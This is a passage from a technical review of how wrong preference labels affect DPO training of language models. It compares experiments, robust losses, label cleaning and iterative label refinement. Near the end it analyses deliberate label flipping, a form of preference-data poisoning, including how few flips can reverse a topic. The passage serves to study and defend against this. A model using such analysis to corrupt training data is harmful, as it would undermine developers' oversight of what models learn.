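| 30% | 58.5% | 40% | 67% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 45% | 60% |

On this reading, performance falls by 17 points rather than 8, mostly in the last two steps, much as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The 25% is an assumption, and a lower figure would make the corrected fall smaller. Systematic errors in the test labels would make the correction unreliable.

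Because HH-RLHF is already noisy, Im and Li used cleaner data, consisting of statements that Anthropic had written to test whether a model has some disposition. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 90% of the statements for each disposition, flipped from 0% to 50% of the labels in steps of five points, and averaged ten runs. For statements about removing safety precautions, whose two groups of embeddings lie fairly close together, accuracy soon began to fall in a roughly straight line. For statements about "acausal trades" (bargains between parties who cannot communicate), the groups lie more than three times as far apart, and accuracy held up to a higher flip rate before dropping more steeply. Accuracy has to reach about 50% in both cases when half the labels are flipped, so a decline that starts later must be steeper.

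A more recent experiment used an automatic labeller's mistakes instead of random flips. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 500 human-labelled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, its labels matched the human labels only 57 to 62% of the time, a noise rate of about 40% if the human labels are treated as correct. They ran DPO on the probe's labels for five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a larger language model as the judge.

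DPO still helped when two in five labels were wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model beat its own SFT checkpoint on 71% of prompts and lost on 19%, and the other four models also won more often than they lost. But all five did worse than a model trained on the original human labels, losing to it on 61 to 67% of prompts.

The researchers also found that, at every model size, the 50,000 probe labels were as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 human labels. Under the scaling rule for random flips, a noisy dataset with error rate ε is as useful as a clean one (1 − 2ε)² times as large. The probe's error rates were 38 to 43%, which gives roughly 1,000 to 2,900 labels. The two ranges agree closely, but this is partly luck, since a probe's errors are not random and the judge was a language model.

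They also trained models on completely random labels. At all five sizes, the probe-labelled model beat these less often than it beat the SFT checkpoint, which suggests that even random labels did some good, or at least moved the models towards something the judge liked. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' 770-million-parameter experiment, in which random labels did harm.

Galatolo and Beloucif also compared DPO with three other preference losses. They concluded that IPO tolerates imperfect labels best, because IPO models trained on probe labels often matched or beat those trained on human labels. There is reason to doubt this, because on the other two datasets, Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on probe labels lost to IPO models trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. If random labels beat informative ones, a small gap between probe labels and human labels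 may only mean that training made little use of either. DPO had the largest gap, but better labels did produce better DPO models.

### Why the curves differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments use different measures. In a win rate against the SFT model, 50% means no improvement over that model. Wu and colleagues instead used GPT-4 to compare their model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and the win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0% when 40% of the labels were swapped. Since 50% on this scale only means matching the dataset's answers, the drop of about five points can't be compared with a drop of 20 or 30 points against the SFT model.

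Preference accuracy measures how often the model can tell which of two given answers people prefer, while a win rate depends on what the model writes. The two can move in opposite directions. In Wu and colleagues' experiments without added swaps, the noise-corrected loss from *Provably Robust DPO* had a slightly higher preference accuracy than plain DPO (64.4% against 63.6%) but a lower win rate (52.2% against 54.4%).

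*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a starker case, using PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film. Of the three losses compared, the one that trains the model to match the labeller's degree of confidence predicted preferences best on average. But its plans beat GPT-4's only 36% of the time, while plain DPO's beat them 66% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a model can fit a distribution of preferences accurately and still have a poor answer as its most likely one. Measuring only preference accuracy as label noise increases could therefore miss most of what users would notice.

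The effect of bad labels also depends on how different the two answers are. In the same dataset, each training pair contained a human's plan and one from PaLM 2-L, a larger model. After DPO, the model predicted preferences between new pairs of this kind with 94% accuracy, but accuracy dropped to 62% on pairs of plans from PaLM 2-L and GPT-4. Human and machine plans are easy to tell apart, so a model can do well on the first test by learning to recognise which plan a human wrote. Flipped labels will do little to stop a model learning such an obvious distinction, just as they had little effect on Im and Li's well-separated statements. Two samples from one small model, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, are harder to tell apart.

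Close pairs can still be useful for training, however. The soft-label researchers removed every pair on which the AI labeller was at least 80% confident, which cut the training set from about 60,000 pairs to 30,000. Plain DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L rose slightly, from 83.2% to 84.8%. Human raters would presumably have disagreed about many of the remaining pairs, and an audit might count many of the labels as noise. But each label recorded which response the labeller thought was more likely to be better, so the small preferences together still provided a useful training signal. The same labeller also judged the results, which will have helped the win rate.

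Some models tolerate wrong labels better than others. Among the three Llama models Im and Li tested, those with more separated embeddings were also more robust to flipped labels. The instruction-tuned model ranked first on both measures and the smallest model ranked last. The benefit of separation levelled off once the groups of embeddings were far enough apart. Most published curves come from models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, often far fewer, and models with better representations might well lose less performance as labels get worse. These experiments give no evidence that a larger model would be safe from labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

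### Labels from small models and hurried people

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested errors of that kind. They were concerned that people will increasingly have to supervise models on tasks they find difficult themselves. Both the example answers for SFT and the preference labels will then contain mistakes, which will come from faulty reasoning rather than misclicks.

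To imitate this, they let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They used three open models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, and three tasks with known answers or an accepted judge:

- GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with the 2B model supervising the 7B one and, separately, the 7B supervising the 70B.
- BIRD, in which the model writes SQL queries for a database, with the 2B supervising the 70B.
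- SaferPaca, a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse, with the 2B supervising the 7B.

For each task, the small model learned from correct solutions to half of the training problems and then wrote its own solutions to the other half. The large model did its SFT on those flawed solutions. A second copy of the small model, the judge, learned to compare answers by picking correct solutions over poor attempts the small model had made earlier in its training. The judge then labelled pairs of the large model's answers for DPO. The researchers ran several rounds, drawing new answers from the latest model each time. They kept only the 15% of labels the judge was most confident about, because in an early test on GSM8K this gave 36% accuracy after one round, compared with 32% when using all the labels.

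SFT worked fairly well. The large model made fewer mistakes on new problems than the small model whose outputs it was trained on, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. It still performed well below the level it reached with correct demonstrations, so DPO had plenty of room to improve it.

Across the four settings, DPO gave little or no gain over SFT, and sometimes a loss. When the 2B model supervised the 7B model on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round of DPO to 35.2%, 34.6% and 34.1% after the next three. Three losses meant to tolerate noisy labels gave similar results, between 33.9% and 35.3% after four rounds. Ye and colleagues suggest that these losses helped so little because they are designed for labels flipped at random, whereas the small judge's errors followed a pattern.

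The flawed labels, rather than the flawed demonstrations, prevented DPO from improving the maths model. The researchers separated the two possible causes with an oracle that always picked the better answer by checking it against the solution. With oracle labels, DPO improved the model whether it had done SFT on the flawed demonstrations or on only the correct ones.

### The dilemma over beta

Ye and colleagues blame overoptimisation, or training past the point where a better score on the training signal still means better answers. The natural response is to raise beta, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. They tried a range of beta values with labels from the small judge, the oracle, and an even mixture of the two.

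With oracle labels, smaller values of beta produced better models, and the largest improvements came with the largest movements away from the SFT model. When the small judge provided the labels, a small beta made the model worse, and only a suitably large one improved it. That improvement was small because a large beta also stops the model from moving far enough to unlearn the errors it picked up during SFT.

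Wu and colleagues had independently found one side of this. When they put low-quality answers into the SFT data and left the preference pairs clean, the best value of beta fell as the share of bad answers rose. A poor starting model needs to move further from its starting point, and a lower beta allows that. They also found that lowering beta did not make up for swapped labels. A developer whose demonstrations and labels are both unreliable therefore needs a small beta for the demonstrations and a large one for the labels.

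The advice to raise beta when labels are bad does not always hold. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty generally did not help against their simulated noise. Their result may not conflict with the one behind that advice, because they started from a fairly high beta of 0.5 and their SFT model had no planted errors to correct. Still, changing beta alone can't be expected to fix a bad dataset.

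### Iterative label refinement

The alternative that Ye and colleagues propose uses the same unreliable comparisons to repair the demonstrations, and then repeats SFT on the improved set. They call it iterative label refinement (ILR), where the "labels" are the example answers and not the marks on preference pairs. One round goes as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each, by SFT.
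2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half that it has not seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Where the judge prefers the new answer, put it into the dataset. In the simulated experiments, at most 15% of the demonstrations could change in a round, starting with those on which the judge was most confident.
5. Train a new model on the revised dataset, starting again from the pretrained model.

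The split matters because a model tends to reproduce the mistakes in its training examples. On prompts it has not seen, it is more likely to produce something more accurate than the demonstration. Restarting from the pretrained model in the last step removes the dilemma over beta, since no penalty keeps the new model close to the old one.

A judge doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose the new answers would correct 20 wrong demonstrations and spoil 20 right ones. Accepting them all gains nothing. A judge that is right 70% of the time accepts 14 of the corrections and 6 of the wrong answers, for a net gain of 8. In general, if the new answers would correct F demonstrations and spoil B, the judge's accuracy must exceed B / (F + B) for a net gain. But when the researchers replaced demonstrations without using the judge, performance fell on every task.

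On GSM8K, with the 2B model supervising the 7B, accuracy over four rounds of ILR was 36.5%, 37.4%, 38.5% and 37.9%. ILR beat DPO in all four settings, and on GSM8K its advantage was greater for the 70B model than for the 7B. These gains are modest. A difference of about four points after four rounds is useful, but ILR never came close to solving the problem of weak supervision, and each round requires training three models.

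Most of ILR's advantage over DPO seems to come from retraining on a repaired dataset. ILR's comparisons may also be easier, because it compares a new answer with a demonstration that reaches a different result, while DPO compares two attempts by the same model, which may both be wrong. But when the researchers gave DPO pairs made from a new answer and an existing demonstration, its accuracy after four rounds was 34.8%, slightly better than ordinary DPO and still three points behind ILR.

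The human study replaced the small models with paid online workers. The workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and the researchers trained Llama 3 70B on these answers. Some were poor. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described a forest missing from the maps. Workers then compared pairs of answers, taking 30 seconds to a minute per pair. They made 1,000 comparisons for each method in each of two rounds. GPT-4o judged the trained models.

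ILR improved the model quickly in both rounds. DPO with a large beta improved it slowly. With a small beta, DPO improved the model quickly at first and then stalled. This failure was milder than in the simulations. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resemble their simulation with bad demonstrations and reliable comparisons, and conclude that people can compare such answers quite well even in a hurry. The human study therefore supports ILR, but gives little evidence that hurried human labels make DPO fail.

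To take part in the study's comparisons, workers also had to pass three screening questions. One asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 5 and offered two correct answers, but workers passed only if they chose the longer one, which gave the formula as well as the result. The study thus excluded workers who preferred the short correct answer, which is a poor way to select judges of honesty and helpfulness.

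### Do correct labels matter more than good answers?

If DPO depends so much on its labels, a developer with a limited budget might spend it all on better labelling. Another option is to keep the labelling as it is and put better answers into the pairs. Published advice seems divided between the two.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared many public preference datasets by running DPO on each. They found that better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, more than switching from DPO to PPO did. They concluded that the quality of the judgements mattered more than the quality of the answers being judged. However, public datasets differ in their prompts, answers and labellers at once, so it is difficult to attribute differences in performance to any one of these.

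Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, had more control over their training pairs. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them from best to worst with a large reward model, and built pairs from chosen tiers. They then used the pairs to train the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for pairs built on UltraFeedback prompts. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares answers to general instructions, and the score is corrected for length. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

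| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |

Better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 11 points, while different rejected answers changed it by 3. In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers the same and swapped only the rejected ones. This widened the quality gap within pairs from 1.3 to 4.5 on the reward model's scale and raised the score by 0.8 points. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant raised the score by 7 to 9 points.

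A variant of their experiment, in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model writes new rejected answers throughout training, helps to explain this. When beta is small, every pair has a weight close to one half. The gradient of log π, averaged over answers that the model itself writes, is zero because the probabilities must add up to one. The rejected answers therefore cancel out on average, leaving approximately the SFT gradient on the chosen answers. This means that much of what looked like learning from comparisons was imitation of good examples. The two methods also gave similar results on UltraFeedback, where this form of DPO scored 37.6 and plain SFT on the chosen answers scored 35.8.

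A third result seems to contradict this. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which neither answer was especially good. The chosen answer always came from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model half that size, with no judge comparing them. The trained models matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3's preference data relied on far stronger models, including GPT-4o. Learning from the difference between two weak answers improved the models, even though imitating weak answers by SFT can make a strong model worse. The DPO stage in *Olmo 3* is based on the same idea and uses deliberately worse rejected answers.

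A formula from Pan and colleagues shows how these findings can all be true. Write w(y) for how often answer y appears as the chosen answer and l(y) for how often it appears as the rejected one. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y) ∝ ref(y) · (w(y) / l(y))^(1/β)

DPO can in principle improve a model even when the chosen answers are less accurate than the model's own. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of questions right, while the chosen answers are right 60% of the time and the rejected answers 50%. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers would pull its accuracy down towards 60%. Under the DPO formula with beta at 1, the odds of a right answer are instead multiplied by (0.6/0.5) / (0.4/0.5), or 1.5, which raises accuracy from 70% to 78%. A smaller beta would raise accuracy further. This idealised calculation treats all right answers as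 one answer and assumes that the model learns the pattern perfectly.

In this example, the chosen answer is wrong in 40% of the pairs that have one right and one wrong answer. The data is still useful because right answers are chosen more often than they are rejected. If 20% of the labels were then flipped at random, training would raise the model's accuracy to only 75%, and if half were flipped, it would stay at 70%. If more than half were flipped, the model would get worse.

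Pan and colleagues never varied label accuracy. The reward model ordered every pair, so all the labels were correct by their own standard. Their results show what matters once the labels are right, but can't show that label accuracy is unimportant. Most of their chosen answers were also much better than those of the model being trained, so it could gain a lot by imitating them. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, the model had nothing to gain from imitation, so the whole benefit had to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

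A wrong label also puts the worse answer in the chosen position, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. Flipping a pair of a best and a worst answer therefore does far more harm than flipping a pair of two good ones. A developer who can afford to check only some labels should check pairs whose answers differ greatly in quality, and look there for mistakes that run in one direction. Weak answers with roughly reliable labels can still improve a model, but excellent answers won't help much if labellers keep choosing the orbit explanation over the tilt.

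## Can a different loss or data cleaning make up for wrong labels?

Checking labels by hand is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to train safely on data with wrong labels. Some change the DPO loss, while others look for suspect pairs and remove them or reverse their labels. Each method assumes something about the errors and works only as well as that assumption fits the data.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

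The simplest assumption is that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, and that the developer knows ε. The DPO loss on a pair with margin m is L(m) = −log σ(m). Swapping the label changes m to −m, so the same pair with the opposite label would have loss L(−m).

Conservative DPO (cDPO), a proposal by Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, mixes the two:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

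cDPO is a form of label smoothing, an older technique that trains a model to be slightly less than certain. With ε at 0.2, the loss on a single pair is lowest when σ(m) is 0.8, a margin of 1.39. Plain DPO would keep widening the margin, so cDPO gives some protection against overfitting to single votes.

It doesn't undo the flips, though. Suppose everyone prefers the tilt answer and chance flips 20% of the labels. The flips have already lowered the ideal DPO margin to 1.39, and smoothing lowers it again, to 0.75. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore subtract the second term instead of adding it. They call the result robust DPO (rDPO):

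rDPO loss = ((1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)) / (1 − 2ε)

This works because noisy labels give the same loss as clean ones on average. If a pair's correct label gives it the margin m, averaging the rDPO loss over the two labels it might receive cancels the L(−m) terms, and the L(m) terms add up to exactly L(m).

DPO weights a pair's gradient by σ(−m), cDPO by σ(−m) − ε, and rDPO by σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε). The table gives these weights for the winter pair when ε is 0.2 and training has given the tilt answer a margin of 2. The last column adds the weights of 80 correct pairs and subtracts those of 20 flipped ones, so a positive number means training still pushes the model towards the tilt answer.

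| Loss | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Net pull of 80 correct and 20 flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −8.1 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −20.1 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 11.9 |

rDPO exactly reproduces the pull of 11.9 that plain DPO would have with 100 correct pairs. But it gives each flipped pair more weight than DPO does and relies on the correct pairs to outweigh the flipped ones, so it is right only on average. The loss on any one pair also varies much more. At a margin of 2, where the clean loss is only 0.13, the flips give the rDPO loss a standard deviation of 1.3 when ε is 0.2 and 4.9 when ε is 0.4, by Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula.

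Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned parameters θ̂ can be from the optimal ones, θ*. In the simplest case, training adjusts d weights on fixed features of the text, using n pairs that vary in every direction of the feature space. Then, with high probability,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ = O( 1 / (sβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n) )

where s is the smallest slope that σ can have over the possible margins. The loss in average reward is at most proportional to this error, with a multiplier that is large if the SFT model rarely writes the kinds of answer that a better policy would. Flips enter the bound only through the factor 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. Squaring it gives the factor by which the amount of data must grow. When training updates the whole network, the bound has a further term that does not shrink as data is added.

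In practice nobody knows ε, and guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. Suppose 90% of labellers would prefer the tilt answer and random flips reduce its share of the labels to 74%. With the correct ε of 0.2, the ideal rDPO margin is 2.20, the same as for clean labels. Assuming 0.1 lowers the margin to 1.39, while assuming 0.3 makes it infinite, because the correction then subtracts more dissenting labels than the data contains. The ideal margin is also infinite at any positive ε when a pair has a single vote. The rDPO weight never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), so this loss gives less protection against memorising mistakes than plain DPO.

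This may be why 0.1 worked best when Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 on real data from HH-RLHF, even though more than 10% of that dataset's labels were disputed in most audits.

### Using the model's margins as evidence

Several newer methods don't need a flip rate. They assume that a partly trained model has learned the general pattern in the data, so a label that strongly contradicts the model is probably wrong. Plain DPO gives the most weight to pairs with such labels, and these methods reduce that weight.

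Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, changes how the losses of separate pairs combine. The derivation considers every reweighting of the dataset within some distance of the original and arrives at

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ · log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

where β′ is a new setting, normally 1. The effect is to multiply each pair's DPO weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), relative to the dataset's average. In the example with 80 correct and 20 flipped pairs at a margin of 2, both kinds of pair end up with a weight of 0.14. The correct pairs then win simply because there are more of them.

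ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, adds a second term to the loss on each pair:

ROPO loss = 4α / (1 + α)² · (L(m) + α · σ(−m))

With α at 14, the value in the main experiments, the correct pair's weight is 0.40 and the flipped pair's is 0.59. If the margin grows to 5, the flipped pair's weight falls to 0.27, but in plain DPO it rises to 0.99.

With β′ at 1, minimising the Dr. DPO loss and minimising ROPO's extra term both maximise the average of σ(m). When a pair of answers has many labels, this average is highest if the model becomes certain of the majority view, however narrow the majority. That makes the extra term immune to random label flips at rates below 50%, as Liang and colleagues prove, but it also turns a 60% preference into a 100% one. They keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly to avoid overriding minority views.

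Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, seek a stronger guarantee, that a flipped pair's influence on the trained parameters falls to zero as its reward gap grows without limit. Statisticians call this property redescending. Their Hölder-DPO replaces the KL divergence implicit in the DPO loss with another measure of distance. In theory, this multiplies a pair's influence by σ(m)^γ, where m is the pair's margin. With γ at its default of 2, a flipped pair at a margin of −2 keeps only 1.4% of its influence. They argue that no earlier variant has the redescending property. This seems to conflict with the gradient given by Wu and colleagues, in which the weight of a badly contradicted pair also falls to zero.

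The proof that Hölder-DPO recovers the clean distribution assumes that the ideal model gives flipped labels almost no probability. That assumption is reasonable when one answer is a good essay and the other is gibberish. But when 60% of people prefer one answer, the ideal model gives the opposite label a probability of 40%. Squaring that gives 16%, which is not close to zero.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair as a mixture of three possibilities: the label is right, the label is flipped, or the answers are tied. It subtracts a running average from the pair's margin and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence for a right label, a low one for a flip, and one near zero for a tie. The three possibilities receive weights that add up to one. The first weight multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, the second the loss with the label reversed, and the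 third a penalty on large margins in either direction. Training starts with plain DPO and gradually brings in the correction, mainly for pairs where one possibility clearly dominates.

These weights are not estimates of the noise rate, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. The flip weight averaged 0.27 when they flipped only 5% of the labels, and 0.47 when they flipped 30%. The subtraction is probably one reason the average is so high even at 5%, since it makes a pair look somewhat suspicious merely for having a below-average margin. The weights still help distinguish flipped pairs from unflipped ones, since with 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time.

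### How large the gains are

The standard test flips 40% of the labels at random. The table compares results from four papers, each of which introduced one of the methods.

| Model and data | Measure | DPO | rDPO | Newer method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large, IMDb film reviews | Average sentiment score, out of 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 | | Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | Wins against the dataset's chosen answers | 49.0% | 53.5% | Dr. DPO, 61.7% | Wu and colleagues |
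| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Wins against an older OpenAI model | 82.7% | 83.2% | ROPO, 87.7% | Liang and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, Reddit TL;DR | Wins against the dataset's chosen summaries | 35.2% | 46.0% | ROPO, 79.2% | Liang and colleagues |
| Ministral-8B, OASST1 conversations | Wins against the dataset's chosen answers | 58.0% | 57.4% | Hölder-DPO, 63.1% | Fujisawa and colleagues |

rDPO did best in the film review experiment. The model had to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier both supplied the original labels and scored the results. Chowdhury and colleagues removed near ties and flipped labels at a known rate, and rDPO matched the score of DPO trained on clean data. In the other four tests, rDPO ranged from 11 points ahead of DPO to slightly behind it. cDPO often did worse than plain DPO. On UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B and 40%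 of the labels flipped, cDPO won 58.9% of comparisons, against 82.7% for plain DPO.

The same correction can be applied to the reward model in RLHF. When Chowdhury and colleagues did this with PPO, the film review score rose from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for PPO with clean labels. Label smoothing did help in this setting, raising the score to 0.87.

Some of the larger gains may not come from handling wrong labels better. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Dr. DPO won 56.7% of comparisons with no labels swapped and 61.7% with 40% swapped. Extra wrong labels shouldn't improve a model, so the win rate must be quite noisy or depend on something other than label quality. On TL;DR, ROPO was 16 to 22 points ahead of DPO even with no labels swapped. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the data already contained wrong labels. But ROPO also replaces some pairs during training with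 new ones, in which the original answer counts as better than one the current model has just written. These new pairs could help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

Another test on UltraFeedback added ROPO's components one at a time. With 40% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B scored 82.7% with plain DPO, 86.3% with the ROPO loss, 88.1% after adding filtering, and 87.7% after also adding the new answers. Most of the gain came from the loss. With no added flips, the ROPO loss alone did slightly worse than DPO.

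Rankings of the methods also change between papers. Cho and colleagues used several methods to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with 30% of labels flipped, and compared each resulting model with a DPO model trained on the original labels. PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons on the Vicuna question set, ROPO 56.9% and Dr. DPO only 33.8%. The set has 80 questions, so each figure has a standard error of more than five points. PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO could therefore be chance, but its lead over Dr. DPO is too large for that. Reducing the weight of contradicting pairs usually seems to help against random flips, but the best method for a new model and dataset is still hard to predict.

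### Removing or reversing suspect pairs

A developer can also clean the dataset and then train with any loss. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model did little against noise, but removing pairs on which a separate reward model was not confident helped against some kinds of noise. According to Liang and colleagues, this filtering was ineffective against labels flipped at random. That makes sense, because a confidence filter mostly removes near ties. It removes many errors if they are concentrated among those pairs, but random flips are just as common among the clear cases that it keeps.

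Finding randomly flipped labels requires comparing each label with a prediction. Partway through training, Liang and colleagues remove the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. With Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, 60% of the pairs removed under the ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% under the ordinary DPO loss. Under DPO, the losses of flipped and correct pairs also became more alike as training went on, as one would expect if the model were memorising the wrong labels.

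Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of labels that are wrong from the trained model's probabilities, then flags that share of the dataset, starting with the least likely labels. Fujisawa and colleagues tested this on the film review task with 40% of labels flipped. At the default γ of 2, the method estimated that 24% of labels were wrong, and 93% of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41% but cut the precision to 83%.

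Even at the low estimate, removing the flagged pairs would reduce the noise rate from 40% to about 24%. Under the scaling rule for random flips, the original dataset is worth 4% as many clean pairs, and the filtered one about 21%. Reversing the flagged labels instead of deleting them would raise this to 37%, because a known flip is as informative as a correct label. This calculation treats the remaining errors as random, which they won't quite be. It supports Cho and colleagues' argument that filtering wastes information, provided that the flags are accurate. If only half the flagged labels are wrong, reversing them introduces as many errors as it fixes.

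Detection of flipped labels was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 wrote replacements for the weaker chosen answers. This is an easy test, because a model can spot one by recognising which answer GPT-4 wrote.

Fujisawa and colleagues also tested the original HH-RLHF data, without artificial flips. Using the small model Phi-2, they estimated that 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every method they tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Cleaning may therefore be more useful than a robust loss, at least on this dataset.

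The estimate is less reliable, because it depends on γ. On the film reviews, the same setting gave an estimate of 24% when the true rate was 40%. Many of the removed pairs also had harmful prompts that a model should refuse, and both answers supplied the information. These pairs weren't ordinary flips, because neither order would be right, so deleting them is better than reversing them.

### Errors that follow a pattern

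Random flips are the easiest errors to correct. When errors depend on the answers, a robust loss can perform worse than plain DPO, as Dr. DPO did in the length experiment from *Learning Where It Matters*. The flips probably taught the model a consistent rule that shorter answers win. A correctly labelled pair in which the longer answer is preferred would then contradict that rule, and Dr. DPO would reduce the pair's weight.

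Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, designed a loss for errors of this kind. Flipping-aware DPO gives every pair its own flip probability, ε(x), and fits the observed labels with

loss = −log((1 − ε(x)) · σ(m) + ε(x) · (1 − σ(m)))

If ε(x) is 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. At 0.5, the pair has no effect, and above 0.5, training moves the model towards the answer marked as rejected. A small logistic regression predicts ε(x) from features such as the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the language model.

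To test it, Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to a random function of such features, so that some kinds of pair had mostly wrong labels. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback picked the better answer in 65.0% of clean test pairs after plain DPO, 64.0% after rDPO, 66.6% after ROPO and 78.9% after flipping-aware DPO. The results for Mistral-7B were similar. At this flip rate, rDPO was less accurate than plain DPO in three of the four combinations of model and dataset tested. For Pythia-1B, its win rate was much higher than plain DPO's on Golden HH but lower on UltraFeedback.

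These results show that developers can correct structured errors if they know roughly what causes them. The test was favourable, though, because the regression used length features and the flips were strongly related to length. Correction also depends on learning some accurate information before the wrong labels dominate training. On Golden HH with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99% when training began with a warm-up for the regression, and 77 to 85% without one.

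The regression has a more basic limitation for the winter pair, which is that its length features don't show which answer is longer. They are the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between them, and neither changes when the answers swap places. From these features, the regression can learn that labels on long or unequal pairs are unreliable, but not that labellers favour the longer answer. A preference for fluency causes the same problem. Labellers with that preference choose wrongly when the worse answer is more fluent and correctly when the better answer is, even if the two pairs look alike on every symmetric measure.

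Deliberate flips are even harder to correct for, because somebody chooses which labels to flip. The bound for rDPO does not cover them, as it assumes that flips are independent of content. Suppose every question in a dataset has many labels and a share p of them favours the right answer. Reversing the majority on one question takes flipping a little over p − 1/2 of its labels, so somebody who can flip a share b of all the labels can reverse up to b / (p − 1/2) of the questions. With p at 0.9 and b at 5%, that is one question in eight, while the same number of random flips would reverse almost none.

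Methods that look for contradictions work when enough honest labels on similar questions remain to teach the model the right pattern, but fail if false labels dominate a whole topic. Limiting how many labels any one source can contribute reduces b. Trusted reviewers can also check a sample of the labels, but the sample should cover each topic separately. If 5% of the dataset were corrupt, a random sample of 100 pairs would almost certainly include some bad labels. If the corruption were confined to a topic that makes up 0.1% of the data, the sample would miss that topic about 90% of the time.

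### Telling a shared bias from a preference

Suppose 40% of the labels on the winter pair favour the tilt answer. This could be because 40% of people prefer it and every label is accurate, or because 90% would prefer it after checking an astronomy textbook but the polish of the orbit answer flips 56% of their labels. The developer would see the same data in both cases, however many labels they collected. Any loss that uses only the answers and their labels would therefore produce the same model in both cases, and that model would be wrong in at least one of them.

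If the second account is true, the robust losses handle this example worse than DPO. With ε at 0.2, rDPO counts some of the votes for the tilt answer as noise and moves the ideal margin from −0.41 to −0.69. With β′ at 1, Dr. DPO has no finite ideal margin and favours the orbit answer without limit. Once PLC-DPO has learned to favour the orbit answer, it may start to reverse labels that were right. Cho and colleagues concede that their evidence may be misleading when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

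Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out what a correction would need. If q is the share of labels favouring the tilt answer, and training multiplies the loss on those labels by g₁ and on the opposite labels by g₂, the ideal margin becomes

log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g₁ / g₂)

If the second account is true, labels favouring the tilt answer need 13.5 times the weight of the others to recover the margin of 2.20, but if the first is true, they need the same weight. Qu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training can find the right weights by adjusting them until the model performs well on a second dataset with clean labels, which provides the outside information.

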